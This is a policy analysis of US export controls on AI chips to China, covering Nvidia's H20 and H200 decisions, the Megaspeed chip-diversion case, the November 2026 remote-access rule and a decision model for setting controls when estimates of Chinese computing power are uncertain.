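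Officials included the condition on link speed because they believed slower links would make it much harder to train large models, which need thousands of chips working together. Nvidia cut the link speed of its chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek then trained V3 on H800s, using software that moved data between chips while the chips were still computing. Officials had underestimated how well Chinese engineers could work around slow links.

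In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added limits on a chip's score per square millimetre. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which lighter restrictions began.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
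| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | – | Allowed |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | – | Restricted |

Officials also had to judge what Chinese factories could make. The 2022 rules were meant to stop them from producing processors more advanced than about 14 nanometres (smaller numbers are more advanced). In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor. A few weeks later Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told Congress that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". She may have been right then, but two years later Huawei was producing hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many of them contained dies that TSMC had illicitly made for Huawei, which came to light only in late 2024.

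### The H20: restricted in April 2025, released in July

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia said officials were worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Commerce probably used the same kind of letter against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The restriction had a good technical argument behind it. The H20's fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, then three months old, write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so they need far more of this kind of computing. The score BIS had used since 2022 did not include memory speed. In this case, officials updated the measure because the technology had changed.

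On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, Huawei could not easily replace the H20, which was a reason to keep the restriction. But on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

Nothing public suggests that the estimate of Huawei had changed in those five weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had restricted. He also argued that selling China one of Nvidia's weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, which did not reduce the security risk.

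The plan to keep China dependent could work only if Chinese companies bought the H20. On 31 July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which the company denied, and then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. American officials seem to have thought more about what Huawei could make than about whether Beijing would let companies buy the H20.

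### How did a high estimate of Huawei support the H200 decision?

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200's performance score is almost seven times the H20's. In January BIS set a new maximum performance score of 21,000 for chips it would consider licensing, more than four times the 2022 limit. BIS had again fitted a threshold to a product, since the new limit was high enough for the H200 but too low for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation.

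An anonymous insider told Bloomberg that officials had judged Huawei's best AI system comparable to Nvidia's. Huawei's system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's uses 72 Blackwells, so the comparison supported selling the H200 only if Huawei could make a great many chips. The insider said the White House expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

The table shows how much the argument depended on that number. Its figures are for a case in which the approved buyers order all 750,000 H200s (about 750,000 H100-equivalents) that their licences reportedly allow.

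| Estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Increase from 750,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| White House, if "a few million" means three million | 2.3 million | 33% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | 85% |
| Institute for Progress, high end | 400,000 | 188% |
| Institute for Progress, low end | 155,000 | 484% |

The sales would add a third to what China was about to get from Huawei anyway if the White House's estimate is right, but would multiply it almost sixfold if the lowest estimate is right. An official could reasonably approve the sales based on the first estimate and refuse them based on the second.

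John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, challenged the White House's figure in a letter to Lutnick. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on technology controls in the Biden administration, also expected fewer 910Cs. Both men opposed the sales, so they had reasons to prefer a low number, but the later evidence about Huawei's memory supply supports their view.

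It is unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. When Trump announced the sales, he stressed the revenue and said President Xi Jinping had responded positively. The Huawei figure came out afterwards, from someone explaining the decision. The administration also used a low figure in June, when Kessler was telling Congress that the controls worked, and a high one in December, when it was defending the sales. The analysts may have received better information in between, but each figure supported the argument the administration was making at the time.

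In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "trivial". Beijing had again discouraged purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. Any mistakes officials made about Huawei therefore did little damage in the first seven months, though the approved buyers could still place large orders.

### What did Megaspeed buy?

The H20 and H200 decisions were about open sales to China. In the Megaspeed case, a company in Singapore received billions of dollars' worth of chips that China could not legally buy, and nobody outside the company seems to have known for certain who was using them.

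Megaspeed, a data-centre company founded by Alice Huang, rents out Nvidia chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned chip sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Three weeks later, according to a New York Times investigation cited by McGuire, a holding company owned by Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new company in Singapore. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after that. At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

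The Chinese technology company Alibaba then agreed to become Megaspeed's main customer. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise billions of dollars, which it spent on chips. The sellers did not need licences because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

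Reuters obtained records of 110 contracts, worth $13.3 billion in total, that Megaspeed approved in 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports the findings and gives the total in Singapore dollars. The total includes loans, customers' deposits and data-centre agreements, so it doesn't measure the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that it also includes about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

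Two of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. One is a deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of an Nvidia rack that holds 72 Blackwells. If the systems were racks of that kind and the two entries do not overlap, they would contain about 76,000 chips, equivalent to 190,000 H100s. That is almost a fifth of Aqib Zakaria's estimate of all the computing power China rented abroad.

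Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. One order was worth $804 million, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These records do not show whether anyone broke the law. If the chips stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia and Alibaba rented them from an independent company, the arrangement was probably legal at the time. If Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company, the sellers needed licences even if the chips never reached China. If someone shipped the chips to China, that was smuggling. The records do not show hardware reaching China or identify the final users.

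Bloomberg found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The finding is the strongest public sign of diversion, though the link to Huang alone does not prove the chips came through Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American rules.

### What did Nvidia and the Commerce Department know?

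The Commerce Department had suspected Megaspeed for about two years before it acted publicly. It opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments did not disclose what the agents found.

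In the same month that investigators asked Nvidia for those records, BIS announced that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Under the rule, companies would generally have needed permission for large shipments to Megaspeed, the region's biggest buyer, which BIS was investigating. By scrapping it, BIS gave up a way to check every large buyer in the region.

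Nvidia's "no sell" list did not stop the supply either, because it applied only to Nvidia's own sales. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from Nvidia's customers, and McGuire thinks Aivres may have been one of them. Companies could sell to Aivres without a licence because the rules did not cover sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. Nvidia now says it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres.

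### Why did action take so long?

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after its agents visited the company. Most accounts of the delay come from unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists their claims by date.

According to these accounts, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had allowed the company to contact them. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Singapore asked the Americans for help in September 2025 and later said it had received only "limited information or assistance".

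Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that Commerce held up the Entity List decision for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. When reporters asked in November about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's role, Trump said, "He might have delayed it." A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules".

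One innocent explanation is that prosecutors asked regulators to wait, as they sometimes do because a public listing can warn suspects and lead them to destroy evidence. But Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents questioned its chief executive. A listing also requires only reasonable cause, a much lower standard than for a conviction.

The case became a scandal in November 2026 because of reports that Alice Huang had been in a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and had helped arrange smuggling. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government calls the accusations groundless, and Reuters could not verify them. Jensen Huang resigned but returned 11 days later. He says he never gave her confidential information. A Justice Department official said the department had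 no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Prosecutors have not announced charges against anyone in the Megaspeed case.

These allegations matter for chip controls because of their timing. The New York Times reported that a classified memo about the relationship reached senior officials in May 2026. The memo is not public, but if the report is accurate, some officials had an intelligence warning about Megaspeed's founder six months before BIS listed the company. In that case, the government would have not acted despite having secret intelligence, an open investigation and Nvidia's own decision to stop selling.

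### What did Jensen Huang leave unanswered?

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in testimony on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought he had become aware of possible smuggling in about 2025.

Huang's written statement on Nvidia's conduct, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more guarded. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," he wrote, adding that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Both claims are about what he or the company believed, and they could be true even if Nvidia had missed obvious warning signs.

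He told senators that diversion happens further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to data centres, which rent them to users. "Obviously they're not my customers," he said of the people at the end of that chain. The length of the chain is a real difficulty, but it is a less convincing explanation for Megaspeed, which Nvidia itself had certified when Megaspeed had hardly any money and no customers.

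Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. Investigators still have to find out how many chips Megaspeed received, which data centres the chips went to and where they are now. A reliable count would also help outside analysts, whose estimates of the computing power China rents abroad differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. Nvidia is still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it learned about from recent news reports.

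Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that can help verify a chip's location. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it. If the software is voluntary, smugglers have the most reason to refuse it, so it will mainly locate chips that have not been diverted.

Other evidence may follow. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

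### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS filed its broadest new chip rule in years on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS had not written it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

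The first part of the rule covers rented chips. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later must apply too. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future chip supplies. BIS will consider applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban.

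The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos an online service shows its users. This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can also train a frontier model, and a data centre's owner may not know which programs a customer is running.

The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. Under this rule, anyone selling chips to Megaspeed in 2024 would have had to apply for a licence first, whether or not officials suspected the company.

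The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to use intermediaries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, as Huawei did at TSMC. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that factories start by presuming that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. The rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer lacks government approval.

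A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations, including the Alibaba subsidiary Apex, to the Entity List, citing possible diversion. The listings apply to named companies, whose owners can start new ones. In 2023, Nvidia approved Megaspeed four days after a corporate reshuffle. The country-wide licence requirement is harder to avoid by starting a new company because it also covers companies that BIS doesn't know about.

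Even the lowest published estimate of China's rented computing power is large enough to justify closing the rental loophole, so officials did not need a precise figure. They also had evidence for some time before November that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on rented chips. The timing of the rule seems to have depended more on politics than on this evidence. It came within two weeks of the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, about a week after the Megaspeed scandal broke and days before Trump left to meet Xi.

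### How much could the new controls achieve?

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. It modelled a lenient policy, under which Chinese companies could rent chips through big American cloud providers, and a strict one, with no more H200 licences and firm enforcement against smuggling and remote access. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in 2030 under each policy.

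| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy more than triples the American advantage if Chinese production grows slowly, but raises it only from threefold to fivefold if production grows quickly. The benefit of strict controls in 2030 therefore depends heavily on Huawei's future output, and American officials have given very different estimates of that output within six months.

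Officials can be more confident about the effect of controls over the next year than by the end of the decade, because Chinese factories could not add much production by 2027. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the American advantage that year, from six times to 12 times.

### The AI Overwatch and MATCH bills

Congress is considering two bills that would leave officials less freedom to decide on chip exports. Neither had become law by 5 December, but McGuire expected both to pass before the end of the year. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will expire with this Congress and have to be reintroduced.

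The AI Overwatch Act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. An earlier version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would have let Congress review and block individual chip sales, as it can with arms sales. If the new version passes, an administration that wants to sell Blackwells to China could not use a new estimate of Huawei's output to justify doing so, even if the estimate were correct.

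The MATCH Act targets China's ability to make its own chips. It would tighten controls on manufacturing equipment, including by banning all exports to China of immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. These machines use ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon and are the most advanced chipmaking tools China can still buy. A ban would have little effect on Huawei's output in 2027, because Chinese factories already own many of the machines, but it could make a large difference by 2030, when Rhodium's two production scenarios are furthest apart.

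### Would better estimates have changed the decisions?

The next table gives the most likely main reason for each decision and whether a more accurate estimate would probably have changed the decision. These judgements rest on public evidence, and classified records could overturn some of them.

| Decision | Most likely main reason | Would a better estimate have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Link-speed condition, October 2022 | Belief that slow links would hinder training | Probably |
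| H20 restriction, April 2025 | The chip's value for running models | No |
| Scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Opposition from industry and the new administration | Probably not |
| H20 release, July 2025 | Trade deal over rare-earth magnets | No |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | Trade, revenue and the estimate of Huawei's output | Possibly |
| Waiting 17 months to list Megaspeed | The criminal case and disputes within the administration | No |
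| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Known use of rented chips, with the scandal forcing the timing | Possibly, by bringing it forward |

A better estimate would probably have changed one of the seven decisions and might have changed two more. At least three seem to have been made for trade or political reasons: the end of the Diffusion Rule, the release of the H20 and the delay over Megaspeed. The H200 decision is the hardest to classify. If the White House had believed Epoch AI's later figure, it would have lost its best security argument for the sale, but Trump would still have had the revenue and his relationship with Xi to consider.

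More precise estimates of China's computing power would not have helped the U.S. government in the Megaspeed case. In late 2023, nobody in Washington seems to have known that Megaspeed, a company with $5.7 million, was about to become a major buyer of restricted chips. A simple check of its accounts and owners could have raised concerns. By June 2025, officials knew enough to send agents to Singapore.

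## What export-control policy makes sense when the estimates are uncertain?

Accurate estimates would have changed few of the major decisions about chips since 2022, but they can still be useful. The value of an estimate depends on how much officials would lose from each kind of mistake.

### When does a better estimate change the decision?

The rule for acting on an unlikely threat also applies to chip exports. Let p be the probability that selling extra chips would give China a dangerous capability it would not otherwise have, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of a needless control, such as lost sales. Selling the chips has an expected loss of p × L and withholding them an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so tight controls are the better choice when

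p > C / (C + L)

Suppose analysts think p is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The table shows how much it would help to find out which.

| | If L is four times C | If L equals C |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for controls | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Better choice if p is 0.3 | Control | Sell |
| Better choice if p is 0.7 | Control | Control |
| Value of learning the true p | Nothing | 0.2 × C |

Let p be the probability that an export control is needed, L the loss from selling when it is needed, and C the loss from controlling when it isn't. If L is four times C, controlling is the better policy at any p from 0.3 to 0.7, so officials can act without waiting for a better estimate. Suppose instead that L and C are both $10 billion and p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. An official who doesn't know which it is expects to lose $5 billion whether she sells or controls. If she learns the true p first,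 she sells at 0.3, controls at 0.7, and expects to lose $3 billion in either case, so it is worth spending up to $2 billion to find out.

The model is easy to misuse because p is how much the chips raise China's chance of getting the capability, not the total chance. If that chance is 60% without the chips and 70% with them, p is 0.1, which is below both thresholds.

The model also assumes that controls are fully effective. If smuggling means a control prevents only half of the loss, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.2 to about 0.33. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 then lead to different policies, so good intelligence is more valuable when controls are less effective.

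Officials can also choose how many chips to sell. When President Trump approved sales of the H200, the Carnegie Endowment argued that the number sold would matter more than the decision to sell. The drawbacks of export controls can also change, because China can retaliate. Its licensing of rare earths has turned the controls into a "two-way leverage contest", according to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*.

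Two officials who agree that p is 0.3 will still disagree about policy if one thinks L is four times C and the other thinks L equals C. Much of the public argument about chips is this kind of disagreement.

### Are the next few years decisive?

Those who want tighter controls often base their case on *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI. RSI is a matter of degree. Laboratories have used AI to write code for years, but they have not yet reached what Rhodium Group calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human help. The dispute is about whether full RSI would give the leader a decisive advantage or bring gradual change.

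Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that there is a decisive period. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stops chip smuggling, offshore chip rental and distillation. If it doesn't, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind. The argument's main premise is that a compute advantage compounds, because laboratories need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that do the research.

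A calculation shows why this premise matters. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its pace of progress doubles. If China's pace also doubles once it reaches the same level, China follows the same path six months later, so the lead stays at six months. If China's pace never doubles, the lead grows to nine months after one year and 15 months after two. A lead as long as Anthropic describes therefore requires something to stop China from speeding up in the same way, and Anthropic expects a chip shortage to do that. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) named energy, talent and compute as the critical resources and argued that China "meaningfully lags only on compute".

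Critics can use Anthropic's own figures against this. In *2028*, published in May, the company wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the growth in recent years. The two statements cover different periods, but the second matters for export controls because algorithms are easier to copy than chips. If China can keep copying them, a chip shortage will slow it less than Anthropic expects. Anthropic replies that finding new algorithms itself takes a lot of compute. That is a good reason to expect a chip shortage to limit China's own discoveries, but a weaker reason to expect it to limit China's use of algorithms discovered elsewhere.

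In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. If the next few years are decisive, however, a delay would be enough. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) calls it hubris to believe that America can "lock in" its advantage.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Anthropic has no detailed answer for most weapons, but it has a better one for hacking, where a government could use a new model within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had the first chance to find flaws in American networks.

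Anthropic's chief executive also wants to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full RSI while the United States "holds the line" on export controls. If such limits became law, the controls would give America time to make AI safer without losing its lead, rather than help it reach full RSI first. A three-month delay for safety work would use up half of a six-month lead, so a country that plans to slow down has more reason to slow its rival too.

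Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. Controls weaken its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. But its position has also cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which it gave up when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025).

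### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others who favour selling chips to China see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI, according to Rhodium Group. They argue that tighter controls would make China build its own chip industry sooner and would waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the same argument. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips.

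The best policy depends partly on whether transformative AI or a strong Chinese chip industry comes first. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, sets out both cases. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, controls could stop China from using it on a large scale. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have good chips of its own by then, and the controls may mainly have cost American companies revenue.

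The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave about a 20% chance that AI will outperform top professionals in every office job before 2039. On that forecast, China would probably have years to improve its factories before AI reaches that level, which supports Huang's side. But AI can be dangerous long before it can do every office job. In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview could find thousands of software flaws.

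ICLE also describes a risk missing from both sides' commercial arguments. A war over Taiwan would probably stop production at TSMC, the island's leading chip manufacturer. If China buys TSMC's chips, it would lose that supply, which is one reason not to attack. Export controls weaken that deterrent. The effect is hard to measure, but even a small increase in the chance of such a war could make C very large.

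The best reply to Huang is that Beijing wants self-reliance whatever Washington does. China started its main chip-industry programmes years before the 2022 controls. More recently, it told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers while the United States was easing its restrictions, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. If Beijing reserves much of the market for Huawei, American sales will mostly provide chips that Huawei cannot yet make, rather than take those customers away.

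In the short term, Huawei also seems to be short of memory rather than customers, and neither banning nor allowing sales of Nvidia's chips can do much to change that shortage. But over ten years, revenue from a protected market could pay for new memory plants, so the self-reliance argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2027.

The claim about dependence has a similar weakness. Supporters hope that companies buying American chips will keep using American software. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that this strategy is borrowed from 5G mobile networks and rests on a misunderstanding of how AI works.

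Chinese sources give some support to both sides. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. He also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to Chinese chips. Another analyst in the article admits that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". This admission is fairly credible because Chinese state media usually have reason to portray controls as futile.

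Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix. But in his written statement, Huang agreed that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. That principle is compatible with limiting sales to China.

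One compromise would be to sell finished chips but restrict the machines that make them. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom ICLE cites, favours this. It would give Chinese companies less reason to buy from Huawei and make it harder for Huawei to expand, but it would also give China more computing power during the years that Anthropic considers decisive.

### What Rhodium's scenarios depend on

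Rhodium Group considers it essential to stop smuggling and unlicensed renting under both the lenient and the strict policies it modelled. Even the lenient policy therefore requires much better enforcement than in the past.

An analyst can roughly convert Rhodium's ratios of American to Chinese computing power into months. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a laboratory with 1/R of its rival's computing power could make up the difference with better algorithms in

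months = 12 × log R / log 6

| Year and policy | Chinese chip production | American advantage | China's total as a share of America's | Months to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, lenient | – | 7 times | 14% | 13 |
| 2027, strict | – | 12 times | 8% | 17 |
| 2030, lenient | Grows slowly | 5 times | 20% | 11 |
| 2030, lenient | Grows quickly | 3 times | 33% | 7 |
| 2030, strict | Grows slowly | 17 times | 6% | 19 |
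| 2030, strict | Grows quickly | 5 times | 20% | 11 |

The months in the table probably overstate the American lead. The same formula converts a sixfold advantage into a 12-month lead, but most leads measured in 2026 were between three and nine months. Chinese laboratories can copy published methods and distil American models, and no laboratory uses its country's entire computing power.

Chinese factories could replace nearly all the computing power that strict controls take away. In 2030, strict controls reduce China's share by 13 or 14 percentage points, and fast growth in Chinese production increases it by the same amount, if the American total is the same in every case. A strict policy with fast Chinese growth leaves America with the same fivefold advantage as a lenient policy with slow growth.

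Chinese chip production is also the hardest part to forecast. Published estimates of Huawei's 2026 output alone differ by a factor of about 15. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which would suggest slow growth. Forecasting output for 2030 also requires predicting how quickly China will learn to make advanced memory and chipmaking machines.

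Strict chip controls are more likely to work if the decisive moment in AI development comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2030. By 2030, officials would also need to have restricted chipmaking equipment.

Rhodium thinks a "muddled path" is more likely than either scenario, with fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers preventing Washington from committing to either policy. China would keep pursuing self-reliance, while America would get neither the full revenue from sales nor the full benefit of controls.

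### Do controls make China harder to see?

Export controls push some chip sales out of company accounts and into smuggling, which is much harder to measure. The range of estimates for China's legal chip imports is about 40% of the central figure, while the range for diverted chips is about twice the central figure.

Controls may also make Chinese companies publish less. DeepSeek could report how many hours it used its H800 chips to train V3 because those chips had been legal to buy. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained a later model on banned chips, and a company that does this has good reason to leave its hardware out of its papers.

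This loss of visibility is a drawback of controls, but not a sufficient reason to drop them. Unlimited sales would let China acquire many more chips, even though Washington could count them much more accurately.

The first effects of the November 2026 rule on rented chips suggest that controls can reduce a trade as well as make it harder to detect. According to reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. Data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Those sales could make the chips harder to follow, especially if the buyers are small, little-known companies.

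Licensed cloud access could give China some computing power while letting the United States see more of how it is used. CNAS (2025) argues that American cloud providers could keep the chips, check customers for military links and cut off those who break the rules. Each contract renewal would also give Washington a chance to negotiate, whereas a customer who buys a chip keeps it for three or four years.

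But cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or report on them to the government, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. A provider also has little commercial reason to look closely at a large customer. Licensed access would improve the government's visibility only if the licence required regular reports on who rents the chips, how many they use and for how long.

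Even then, the provider might not know what a customer is training. Chinese companies may also refuse to use data centres that American agencies can monitor, or Beijing may discourage their use, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chips. And cutting off a customer doesn't remove a model it has already trained and downloaded.

The November rule requires a licence only above a combined performance score of 12 million, across one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about four months to do all the computing DeepSeek needed to train V3. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but could easily run a finished model for many users.

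IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that American law clearly covers the sale of a chip, but does not clearly cover renting the same chip over the internet. The November rule partly avoids this problem by controlling shipments of chips to the data centres. RASA, a bill before Congress, would give BIS clear authority over remote access itself. The Carnegie Endowment reports opposition from industry and foreign governments, which fear the new powers would be too broad.

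### Steps that officials can reverse

When the estimates are poor, it helps to choose policies that officials can change as they learn more. Suppose L equals C, and a six-month wait would reveal whether p is 0.3 or 0.7. The information is worth 0.2 × C, so waiting makes sense if the lost sales and other harm over those six months come to less than that. The official should keep the controls while she waits, because she can approve a sale later but can't recall chips already in China.

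Controls can have permanent effects too. If a six-month ban persuades a Chinese company to build a memory plant, the plant will still be there after the ban ends. This risk is probably small for short bans, because Beijing was already supporting such plants. The risk grows if buyers come to expect that American supplies will never be reliable.

Selling chips in small batches is a compromise. The Carnegie Endowment suggested limiting H200 shipments and using each one as leverage, which would also limit the damage if the initial estimate was wrong. The limit should depend on total computing power. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) criticises rules that try to keep China's chips one generation behind, because enough older chips can match a smaller number of new ones.

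However, a limit based on totals is sensitive to errors in the count. Suppose America has 18 million H100-equivalents and wants to keep at least five times as many as China, so China's total must not exceed 3.6 million. If China has 3 million, America can sell it 600,000 more, but if it really has 4 million, America should sell none. Officials can allow for such errors by setting a lower limit.

### Triggers and review dates

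Officials can also decide in advance which events would change a policy. The triggers in the table are illustrations, not existing rules.

| Event | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A government test puts a Chinese model within three months of the best American one in hacking | Pause new chip licences for 90 days | It covers only models that testers can run |
| Licensed sales to China reach a fixed total | Stop further sales until a review | It leaves out smuggled and rented chips |
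| Engineers find Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory in large numbers of Huawei chips | Review both chip and equipment controls | A few samples may not show how much China can make |
| A licensed cloud customer refuses an inspection | Suspend its access | It may already have trained its model |

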